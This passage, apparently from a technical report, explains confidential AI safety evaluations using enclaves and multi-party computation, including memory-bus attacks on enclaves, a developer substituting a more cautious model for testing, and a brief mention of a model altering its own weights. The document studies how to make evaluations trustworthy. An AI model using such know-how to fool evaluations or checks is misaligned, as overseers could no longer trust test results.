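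Finally, both sides have to trust the program they approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to read the source code, but warn that this is not enough if only one party builds the program from it, since that party could secretly alter the program. This is why both sides build it in step 2. Getting identical results is hard because every build tool has to produce exactly the same output each time. The program also includes other people's code, such as the library that runs the model, and any of it could contain a vulnerability. But the same loader can serve many models, so two institutions can reuse one careful review across many tests.

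### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies the code running in the enclave but doesn't show whether that code is safe. Suppose the program in case A contains a forgotten line that writes each prompt to a log file outside the enclave. The measurement would still match and the signature would still be valid, but the prompts would leak. The code review has to catch this, and it has the same limits as code review for remote execution.

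The test can also be flawed. If the evaluator's answer key is wrong for 100 of the 1,000 prompts, a model that answers every prompt correctly scores 90%, and the enclave signs that score like any other. The developer cannot point out the mistake because it receives only the score.

Attestation also does not establish where the program is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into the protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. An attacker can redirect a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine without the sender noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.

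For a safety test, the most important gap is that the measurement doesn't cover the model's weights. It covers the loader, which is the same for every model, and the weights arrive later as an encrypted file. A cheating developer can therefore supply a more cautious version of its model for the test, and every check in steps 4 and 5 will still pass.

Closing this gap takes two additions. First, the developer publishes a hash of the deployed model's weights before the test. The program in the enclave then hashes the weights it has decrypted and includes that hash in the signed result. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash, so the developer can publish it without revealing them. If the two hashes match, the evaluator knows that the tested model is the one the developer committed to.

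That still does not show that the public gets the same model. For that, the developer would also have to run its public service in enclaves whose attestations include the hash of the weights they load. The hash should cover the system prompt and safety filters too, since a developer can change a product's behaviour without changing its weights. Zero-knowledge proofs could also show that a public answer came from the committed weights. Until developers do either, an evaluator can send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. This would expose a crude substitution but probably not a careful one, because the same model often answers the same prompt in different ways.

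A published hash has some value even without the second addition. If investigators later obtain the deployed weights, they can show whether the developer tested a different model.

### Attacks through the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the memory bus, the wires that connect a processor to its memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory. A fourth attack followed in September 2026. In the table, DDR4 is the older type of server memory and DDR5 is the current one.

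| Attack | Enclaves affected | Stated cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | up to $1,000 | SGX secrets, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | under €50 | access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD enclave, false NVIDIA attestations |
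| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | $159 in parts | protected memory and false attestations on TDX, less on AMD |

The costs of the two DDR4 attacks come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) and from KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works. Chuang and colleagues, who carried out TEE.fail, write that earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. The $159 figure for DDRop comes from *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) and excludes the cost of labour and the research itself.

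The attackers need physical access to the server, and for TEE.fail and DDRop they also need control of its software. The physical access can be brief. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) repeats an estimate of three minutes for TEE.fail, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives 15 minutes. With DDRop, the attacker does everything else through software once the board is in place.

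Stolen attestation keys do more damage than stolen data, because they undermine the check that everyone else relies on. A key from a fully updated Intel machine let Chuang and colleagues sign attestations for computers that had no enclave. They also presented a different computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, and ran GPU programs without protection while the checks succeeded. In case A, the evaluator's key server would receive a valid signature and the approved measurement, so it would send the prompts' decryption key to an ordinary computer whose owner could read them.

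DDRop changes what the memory holds, whereas the earlier DDR5 attack only observed it. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that the processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so it accepts old data as new. On TDX, the researchers read the memory of a protected virtual machine and gave a machine of their own the attestation of a trusted one. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that Intel's stronger, optional protection mode would stop the memory reads but not the attestation attack.

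The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because KU Leuven describes Battering RAM as leaving no trace, and the victim in the DDRop experiments kept running normally. The attacks also contradict a vendor's claim, repeated in RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

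### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results but say their enclaves were never supposed to withstand physical attacks. After WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data, as it had stated in 2021. It declined to register the attacks as vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer processors. AMD said it planned no mitigations, both in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a reply to researchers from the Battering RAM team, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a reply to TEE.fail. Both companies gave the same answer to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. NVIDIA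 acknowledged the TEE.fail findings, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

The position is consistent with what the chip makers had published, but it fits poorly with the usual reason for buying an enclave, which is to avoid trusting the machine's operator, the one party that always has physical access. The companies also have little choice for processors already in use. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption circuit. AMD could do something about a different physical attack, and its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers updates even though it calls that attack out of scope too.

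Intel advises customers to check how well the machines they use are physically protected, and says platform owners can identify their own machines during attestation. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting attestations only from listed processors. Either measure would stop a stranger with a stolen key and a computer at home. Large data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks, so the remaining danger comes from people with a reason to be inside. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention technicians, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access.

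### When the developer owns the data centre

Some developers run their own data centres, and Google also rents out enclaves to others. If the test in case A takes place in the developer's building, the developer employs the guards. Its staff control the machine's software and can open the server at any time, for as long as they need. Checking that the machine is in a known, secure location doesn't help the evaluator here, because the location belongs to the developer, which the enclave is supposed to keep out.

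The enclave still improves on an API, since the developer no longer receives readable prompts by default. To read them, someone would have to deliberately install a device to attack the hardware and keep colleagues quiet about it, and the company would risk its reputation if one of them talked. That is probably enough protection for most test questions, but not against a cheating developer with a lot at stake, because the equipment costs almost nothing and the evaluator may never find out. The evaluator's inspectors could examine the server, but they would have to guard it throughout the test, since someone can install DDRop's board in minutes.

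If the machine is moved to the evaluator's building, the evaluator's staff could instead attack the enclave to get the weights, which are worth far more than a set of prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report on securing model weights that, for its two highest security levels, recommends enclaves with protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD say their enclaves do not offer this protection, so a developer that follows the report has good reason to refuse this arrangement.

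Each side is therefore safest with the machine on its own premises. The obvious compromise is a data centre that belongs to neither. This again requires a neutral intermediary, but one that stores only encrypted files and has to be trusted only to keep people away from the hardware.

Petrie and colleagues propose to build that protection into the equipment. They would seal each AI chip, its memory and a second processor that checks its work in an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anyone tries to open it. One use they list is evaluation that protects both sides' secrets. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments, and its design would have to be public so that rival states could trust it. They are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. As of 2025, the enclosure was still a proposal.

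## Enclave evaluations tried in 2024 and 2026

Two projects have done roughly what case A describes, running one institution's model on another's questions inside an enclave. Both used PySyft to manage code and approvals. The first, in 2024, was a trial run with a public model and public questions. The second, in 2026, used a Google model with secret weights and prompts their owners had kept unpublished.

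### The rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a test that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff of Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released publicly in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions, as a stand-in for a confidential test.

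Each organisation set up a PySyft server with its asset and a mock version. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine that combined AMD's SEV-SNP with an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestations. A researcher wrote the evaluation program against the two mock versions and submitted it with policies on its inputs, its outputs and how it would run. Staff at both organisations then read and signed the code. In remote execution, normally only the data holder approves the run, but here either organisation could stop it. Once both had agreed, their servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave, which ran the test, gave the researcher the result, and shut down.

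With everybody on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, writing the program together and agreeing to it. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues conclude that future work should look for ways to reach agreement faster, since ordinary engineering can speed up the other steps.

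The 96% would not carry over to a real evaluation. GPT-2 needs almost no time for five rows, whereas a large model can take hours to answer thousands of prompts. People would also need more time, because reviewing an unfamiliar program takes longer than reviewing a short one that everybody on the call helped to write. The 28 minutes of discussion were already long for five questions whose answers nobody needed, and they exclude the time each organisation needed to get permission to take part. The team had planned to assess that time but gives no figure for it.

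The 2026 project, which used real secrets, reached the same conclusion. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead, are now the main bottleneck, although they don't report how long the agreements or the review took. Two institutions can spread this work over several tests by approving a program once and reusing it. If they had used the 2024 program on ten models, the agreement would have taken less than three minutes per model.

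Neither side put real secrets at risk in the rehearsal, so it did not test whether their security staff and lawyers would have allowed such secrets into the enclave. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole architecture, which is already public, but a developer would want to hide the architecture of a newer model. The test ran on one GPU. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that when a model is spread over many GPUs, the timing of messages between them could reveal how the developer's system works. Participants also found the process too technical and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

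### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two evaluations of its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran one with prompts from MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts, meant to elicit content that is harmful in Singapore's context. The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues describes AVERI's evaluation in some detail but adds almost nothing about Singapore's.

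AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a benchmark of how AI systems respond to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. AVERI used prompts from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and the companies that supplied them had accepted strict non-disclosure terms. A single test through an API would spoil such a reserve, because the developer could keep the prompts.

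The evaluation ran on a Google Cloud machine with one H100 GPU and an Intel processor protected by TDX. Google sent the model's weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection. Google's server software then ran the model and exchanged messages with other programs through a channel inside the machine, so prompts could reach the model without crossing a network.

The choice of machine reveals an upper limit on the model's size. A model that fits into one H100's 80 gigabytes at two bytes per weight has fewer than 40 billion weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list the size of the weights among the details that developers can regard as highly sensitive. They work for Tinfoil, a company that rents out enclaves. Google presumably did not mind revealing this limit, but a developer with an unreleased model might.

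### Approving code that contains secrets

In case A, both sides can read the whole evaluation program. This is often unrealistic, because the code that runs a commercial model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's scoring code may show what it is looking for. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer collects the weights and the code that runs the model, the evaluator collects its prompts and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
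2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off, but has no other power that the other side lacks.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its asset for the other to practise on. If the model has a standard interface, they can skip this.
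5. Each side uploads its secret asset and its code, with the sensitive passages blacked out for the other side.
6. Each side reads the other's code, receives proof that the hidden passages use only permitted operations, and approves or refuses.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

The proof in step 6 works because a language model is a long series of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. A developer may want to hide how it combines these operations, but the operations themselves come from public libraries such as PyTorch, and an operation like addition cannot send anything over a network. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden passages of code call only functions on an agreed list. The evaluator then knows that those passages cannot send its prompts out, without learning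 how the model works. The enclave's operating system must also not support remote login, a keyboard, a mouse or a screen, since an administrator could use any of these to change the code after the check.

The list blocks network access but does not control what the result contains. Hidden scoring code that can reach the weights could use ordinary arithmetic to write a few of them into the last decimals of a score, much as the dishonest researcher in case B could hide a date of birth in an average. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the list for evaluators should also exclude operations that leak intellectual property. But whether an operation leaks anything depends on how a program uses it, and a useful list has to allow multiplication. Rounding the score, or giving the scoring code only the model's answers, would be a better defence.

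In the Gemini evaluation, the check did not cover all of the code. Google's software uses the company's own versions of some operations, and replacing them with public ones would have required more engineering than the project could take on, so outsiders could not inspect some of the code and the list could not cover it. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

AVERI therefore ran its prompts alongside code that only Google could read, and had to trust that this code did not send them anywhere. An accidental leak is still less likely than with an API, because software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk, using keys that exist only in the enclave's protected memory. The list was supposed to prevent deliberate leaks, but it could not prevent them for the uninspected code.

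### Who could see what

The table shows who had access to the main items in AVERI's evaluation.

| Item | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | yes | no |
| Code that runs the model | yes | in part |
| Prompts | no | yes |
| Model's responses | no | yes |
| Evaluation code | for approval, possibly with passages hidden | yes |
| Scores | not stated | yes |

OpenMined confirms that Google could not see the prompts or responses in either evaluation and neither evaluator could see the weights. The two entries on evaluation code and scores are less certain, because the procedure lets the evaluator hide passages and lets the two sides choose who gets the result, and Trask, Messing and colleagues do not say what AVERI and Google chose.

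Their diagram of the method shows the enclave sending only summary figures to the evaluator. In practice, AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and graded them outside the enclave, so the answers did not have to be scored inside it as in case A. The graders were allowed to know the prompts, so they could take their time and use human judgement. Google gave up some output privacy, but no more than it does when it answers the same prompts through its API.

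MLCommons, the data holder, did not get the same protection as AVERI, because AVERI encrypted the prompts and so must have had them in readable form. MLCommons had to trust AVERI not to keep or pass on copies. The two organisations already knew each other well, since AVERI had representatives in the MLCommons working groups that defined AILuminate's hazards. A data holder that did not trust its evaluator could encrypt the prompts itself and upload them directly, but would then need another way to have the responses judged.

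### No published score

Neither the technical report nor Google's announcement gives the number of prompts, the scores or the running time. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the report for the findings, but it records only that the evaluation took place. It gives the version of AILuminate that AVERI used as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. Its figure of less than 5% for the enclave's slowdown comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the evaluation.

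The lack of a public score matters little if the aim was to show that the procedure works, but the argument for hiding the prompts is that they produce a score outsiders can trust more. The evaluation would have been more useful if AVERI had also run AILuminate's public practice prompts. If the model had done much better on those than on the reserve prompts, that would have been a sign of contamination. Similar results would have given people more reason to believe the public scores.

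The report's 30 authors all belong to participating organisations, and half are at Google. Its first author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations, and OpenMined names Google among its early funders. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that outside evaluators in general face a lopsided relationship with AI companies and potential conflicts of interest. The report's authors had to be close to the project to describe it, and they admit several weaknesses. But no independent group has yet examined the system or repeated the evaluation.

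The participants call the model "frontier class", which overstates its standing. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) described it in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) gives results for a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in March 2026. By the time of the announcement, anyone had been able to buy access to the tested model for over a year.

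The claim to be first also depends on that phrase, because MedPerf had already tested encrypted medical models in Google's enclaves, as Trask, Messing and colleagues mention. The Gemini evaluations still went well beyond the 2024 rehearsal, because Google's security and legal staff had to approve putting a real commercial model into the enclave, and the evaluators had to risk real prompts. Evaluating a large model before its release would be even harder, because it would need many GPUs and the developer would have more secrets to protect and less time. Trask, Messing and colleagues name larger clusters and better concealment of the model's architecture as the next steps.

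### Google's machine and Google's signature

The report's threat model assumes a dishonest cloud provider. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that an enclave makes cheating very hard because the provider would have to collude with the chip maker. Customers who think such collusion is unlikely can trust the enclave.

Google was both the developer and the cloud provider in the Gemini evaluations. It owned the machine, supplied the operating system inside the enclave, and ran the services that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore relied on Google for much of its assurance that Google could not read its prompts.

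This falls short of the design that the same report recommends, in which anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from public source code, get identical files and check the attestation without relying on a central service. Only the chip maker's low-level software is exempt. But outsiders cannot exactly reproduce Google's operating system for enclaves, because building it requires Google's private signing keys.

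Trask, Messing and colleagues reply that the system's source code is open, that outside parties have validated the build process, and that Google publishes the expected measurements. They accept that AVERI had to trust Google more because of its role in the verification, and promise to return to the problem. Google already offers a partial remedy by letting customers have Intel check the attestation instead.

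The report also claims that a cloud provider could not recover readable data even by physically inspecting the machine's memory, which is too strong. TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel machines without Intel's help, so a cloud provider would not need the chip maker's help either. Still, Google seems very unlikely to go to this trouble over safety prompts for one of its cheapest models.

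The report does not mention a published hash of the weights either. AVERI could still have compared the enclave's answers with those of the public service, because the model was already on sale. An evaluator of an unreleased model could not make that comparison.

Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help with tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. They suggest that if a model changed its own weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But enclaves usually measure software as it loads, which would not detect a later change. The enclave would have to keep measuring itself during the test, and the report does not explain how.

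### The term "double-blind"

Google and its partners call this a double-blind evaluation, meaning that the evaluator cannot see the developer's weights and the developer cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The term is best known from medicine, where neither the patients in a double-blind drug trial nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug and who received a placebo, so that their expectations cannot influence the results.

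In the Gemini evaluations, AVERI's staff knew whose model they were judging, so someone with a high or low opinion of Google could have marked its responses accordingly. A reader who takes "double-blind" in the medical sense would think the scores were protected against this. Such protection would be easy to add by mixing the responses with those of other models and removing the names before grading.

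Trask, Messing and colleagues also use the phrase "mutual secrecy", which describes the arrangement better than "double-blind" and which nobody would confuse with a trial design. "Double-blind" is still defensible, because each side in the Gemini evaluations was blind to something and the term does not always refer to a drug trial. Academic journals also use it for review in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names.

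They also refer to "cryptographic guarantees", which is only partly right. The encryption and signatures are cryptographic, but they protect the prompts only as long as the chip's keys stay secret and the approved code works as intended.

### Other developers and the US government

As of early October 2026, no other developer appears to have tested a secret model in this way. The nearest case is a feasibility study by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, which ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs. The model is far too large for one H100, and the study shows that an enclave can now span several GPUs, which was not yet possible in April 2025, according to Petrie and colleagues. However, GLM-5.1's weights, like GPT-2's, were already public.

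Unlike the Gemini evaluations, the study looked inside the model. It used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave, report that the enclave slowed this work by 33 to 38%, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary use of a model.

The difference comes from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. Producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes hundreds of small operations. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. vllm-lens has to run its own code between operations, so the processor must send every instruction separately, and the enclave slows that traffic.

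In one set of measurements, a job took 0.445 seconds in the normal mode without an enclave, 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens, and 2.168 seconds with vllm-lens in an enclave. vllm-lens therefore accounts for most of the delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma think replaying the recording for every layer the evaluator does not want to inspect would recover some of the time.

In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US agency that tests AI models. They will work together on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. The partners plan to use PySyft, and NIST wants the results to inform voluntary standards and advice on measuring, for example, how much AI raises workers'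 productivity. They do not appear to have published anything from the agreement yet.

Six months is short for such work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on a separate agreement between the same centre, since renamed, and the company Scale AI. The partners announced the agreement in February 2025, and its first benchmark, 600 chemistry questions called DualChem, came out in October 2026. Scale has already run it on about 30 leading models, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the questions must be ones no model has ever seen. The work with OpenMined could therefore help protect benchmarks like DualChem.

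## How secure multi-party computation works and what it costs

In secure multi-party computation, each institution uses its own ordinary computers, and they exchange numbers that look random until the institutions have jointly worked out the answer. This takes far longer than an ordinary computation, but it doesn't rely on a special chip. An enclave is only as safe as the keys in its chip, which someone with access to the machine may be able to extract.

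### Adding numbers that nobody shows

Suppose three institutions have tested the same model and found 12, 30 and 7 failures. They want to know the total, but none will reveal its own count. They do all their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101, so 100 + 3 gives 2 and −1 becomes 100.

Each institution splits its count into three shares. It draws two of them at random from 0 to 100 and chooses the third so that all three add up to the count modulo 101. Institution 1, whose count is 12, draws 45 and 80. These add up to 24 modulo 101, so its third share is 89. It keeps the 45 and sends the 80 to one of the other two institutions and the 89 to the other. Those institutions split and share their counts in the same way.

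| | Held by institution 1 | Held by institution 2 | Held by institution 3 | Sum modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of institution 1's count | 45 | 80 | 89 | 12 |
| Shares of institution 2's count | 17 | 62 | 52 | 30 |
| Shares of institution 3's count | 93 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Sum of the shares held | 54 | 46 | 50 | 49 |

Each institution adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The announced sums are 54, 46 and 50, which give the total of 49.

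Institutions 2 and 3 learn nothing about institution 1's count even if they compare the shares it sent them, 80 and 89. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 100, and each possibility gives a different count. Real systems use a much larger modulus, such as 2^64, because with a modulus of 101 a total of 150 failures would come out as 49.

### Multiplying with a random triple

Running a language model consists mostly of multiplications, which are harder. If two parties each hold one share of x and one share of y, the product xy contains terms that combine one party's share of x with the other's share of y, and neither party can calculate those terms alone. In 1991, the cryptographer Donald Beaver described a solution that uses two random numbers, a and b, and their product c, all prepared in advance. The parties hold shares of all three numbers but do not know the numbers.

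In case A, the developer's model might contain the weight x = 6, and the evaluator's prompt might produce the number y = 7 that the model has to multiply by it. Let a = 20 and b = 33. Their product is 660, so c = 54 modulo 101. The multiplication then takes three steps:

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. They exchange the results and learn d = x − a = 87 and e = y − b = 75.
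2. Each party uses its own shares to calculate its part of c + d·b + e·a + d·e. Only one of them adds the last term, which both know.
3. The two parts are shares of the product: 54 + 2,871 + 1,500 + 6,525 = 10,950, which is 42 modulo 101.

The formula works because x = a + d and y = b + e, so x·y = a·b + d·b + e·a + d·e. The table shows one possible set of shares.

| | Developer's share | Evaluator's share | Value modulo 101 |
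|---|---|---|---|
| x | 50 | 57 | 6 |
| y | 81 | 27 | 7 |
| a | 90 | 31 | 20 |
| b | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| c | 70 | 85 | 54 |
| d (opened) | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| e (opened) | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| x·y | 47 | 96 | 42 |

The opened values reveal nothing about x or y because a and b are random. The evaluator sees that d is 87, which fits x = 6 with a = 20 and x = 50 with a = 64 equally well. Every possible weight has exactly one matching a, and every value of a is equally likely. For the same reason, the developer learns nothing about y from e. The parties keep the result, 42, as two shares without opening it, and use those shares in the next step of the calculation.

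This holds only if the parties use each random number once. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), which describes a system for running language models on secret inputs, points out that if two secrets are masked with the same random number, the difference between the opened values equals the difference between the secrets. A large model therefore uses a very large amount of random material. A third party, called the dealer, can prepare this material, or the two parties can generate it themselves with slower cryptography.

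Garbled circuits are an older method that does not use triples. One party writes the function as a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two bits into one. For every wire in the circuit, it draws two random labels, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. For each gate, it then encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels and shuffles the results into a table. The other party receives one label per input wire, through an exchange that does not reveal its own input bits. It can decrypt exactly one output label at each gate, but it does not know which bit that label stands for. At the end, a separate small table translates the final labels into the result. The method needs only a few messages, however long the calculation is. But multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes thousands of gates, so the encrypted tables for a language model would be enormous.

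### The imaginary trusted third party

Cryptographers define the security of these protocols by comparison with an imaginary trusted third party. Each party privately gives it their inputs, and it computes the agreed function, announces the result and discards everything else. A protocol is secure if the parties learn no more from running it than they would learn from this third party.

To prove this, cryptographers show that a party could have invented all the messages it received. In the counting example, institution 2 knows its own count, its own shares and the total of 49. It received 80 and 5 as shares, then the sums 54 and 50. It could have drawn 80, 5 and 54 at random and calculated that the last sum had to be 50. Since it could have produced equally convincing messages, it learned nothing from the real ones except the total.

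For a language model, the definition has to allow some extra leakage. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a survey of 62 systems, notes that prompt length, token count and traffic volume can remain visible. The model's architecture usually does too, because both sides have to know which calculation they are running.

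### Curious parties, cheats and collusion

The proof for the counting example assumes that everyone follows the protocol. An institution that is curious but follows the protocol learns only the total. Institution 3 could cheat by announcing 51 instead of 50, and the others would believe there had been 50 failures. In longer protocols, a cheating institution can sometimes also extract secrets by sending false messages.

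To catch such changes, the parties can attach a tag to every shared number. Suppose they hold shares of a key, 5, that none of them knows. Alongside the total of 49, they compute shares of its tag, 5 × 49, which is 43 modulo 101. To raise the total by 1 undetected, a cheat must also raise the tag by 5, but can only guess that amount. The guess succeeds about once in 100 attempts with a modulus of 101, and practically never with the much larger moduli used in real systems. A cheat can still stop the protocol before it finishes.

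How many parties must collude to break the secrecy depends on how the protocol splits the secrets. With additive shares, as in the counting example, everyone who holds a share has to collude, including the secret's owner. PUMA (2023) uses three servers, any two of which can reconstruct all the secrets. SIGMA (2024) and FuseFSS use two servers and a dealer. The two servers can reconstruct the secrets together, and so can either server with the dealer's help, because the dealer knows the masks. In BumbleBee (2025), the two sides compute alone, so neither has a third party to collude with.

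These four systems protect only against curious parties. Protocols with tags can keep inputs secret and detect false results even if all parties but one cheat together, whereas three-server protocols that protect against cheating usually tolerate only one cheat. Protection against cheating requires much more computation, and Das and colleagues found it in just 4 of the 62 systems they surveyed. Adding parties makes collusion harder but also slows the system. In tests on small networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that each answer took under a second with two parties and several seconds with five, even without network delays.

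### A secret model on secret prompts

Case A, with its 1,000 secret prompts and secret weights, would go like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the function: the model's architecture, the scoring rule, and a single number as the result.
2. The developer splits every weight into two shares and sends one of them to the evaluator. The evaluator does the same with its prompts and the expected answers.
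3. A dealer, or a preliminary protocol between the two sides, supplies the random material.
4. The two sides' computers work through the model layer by layer, exchanging masked numbers.
5. They compare each answer with the expected one, still in shares, and add up the matches.
6. They exchange their shares of the total and learn that the model answered 712 prompts correctly.

With secure multi-party computation, neither the model owner nor the evaluator has to trust a chip maker or let the other guard the machine. The evaluator receives a share of the model that is as large as the model itself but contains only random numbers. Neither side can run another test alone, because each holds only one share of everything. If people have to grade the answers, the two sides can reveal them only to the evaluator.

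The developer has to reveal the model's architecture, which an enclave could hide. The developer also has to take part in the computation, so an evaluator cannot run such a test through an ordinary API. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that every cryptographic method it reviews for keeping prompts secret requires the developer's participation.

### Cheap products and expensive comparisons

Language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer multiplies large tables of numbers (matrices), then applies functions that need more than addition and multiplication. GELU reduces most negative numbers to almost zero, softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to one, and layer normalisation rescales the numbers.

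Matrix products take most of the time on an ordinary computer, but relatively little with secret shares, because the triple trick works on whole matrices. The parties mask both matrices, exchange the masked versions once, and do the remaining work on their own machines, so one exchange is enough for millions of multiplications.

The other functions are harder because they depend on how large a number is, which no single share reveals. Modulo 101, the numbers from 51 to 100 stand for negative values, so 95 means −6. If the developer's share is 50, the number is 6 when the evaluator holds 57 and −6 when it holds 45. The developer therefore cannot tell whether GELU should keep the number or reduce it to almost zero. Traditional protocols find the sign in many small steps, and each step has to wait for a message from the other side.

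SIGMA and FuseFSS avoid most of this waiting with function secret sharing. Suppose the dealer has chosen the mask 40 for a value of −6. The parties open the masked value, 95 + 40, which is 34 modulo 101. With this mask, every negative number ends up between 91 and 100 or between 0 and 39. The dealer has hidden that range in two keys, one for each party. Each party applies its key to 34 and gets one share of the answer "negative". Neither learns the range or the answer. The comparison no longer needs a long exchange, but the dealer has to make new keys for every number in every layer.

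FuseFSS needs 11.9 gigabytes of these keys to process one 128-token prompt with GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights. The two servers then exchange another 0.78 gigabytes, about three times the size of the model. Without secure computation, they would exchange only the prompt and the answer.

Longer prompts make this worse, because a transformer relates every token to the others. When Ma and colleagues lengthened the input for BERT-base, a text classifier of similar size, from 32 to 512 tokens, the traffic rose from 0.18 to 6.3 gigabytes, 35 times as much for 16 times the text. Slower networks and longer distances also add time. With 128 tokens, BERT-base took 1.15 seconds on their equipment. They estimate 3.4 seconds on a fast local network and 9.9 seconds on a slower one with a delay of 4 milliseconds. The delay across an ocean is many times longer.

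Most systems replace the difficult functions with simpler approximations to save time. Das and colleagues count 40 systems that approximate the model, 14 that modify it and only 7 that run it exactly. The evaluator may therefore be testing a slightly different model from the one the public gets. Ma and colleagues report that their approximations do not reduce accuracy. A developer could check this for its own model, without cryptography, by running both versions on public prompts.

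### What 1,000 prompts would cost

The model has to produce only one token to answer a multiple-choice prompt. The table applies recent measurements to 1,000 such prompts. The FuseFSS figures come from Ma and colleagues and those for BumbleBee from Das and colleagues.

| System and model | Setting | Per prompt | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS (2026), GPT-2 | two curious servers and a dealer, one GPU each, 128 tokens | 1.07 seconds, 0.78 GB | 18 minutes, 0.78 TB, plus 11.9 TB of keys |
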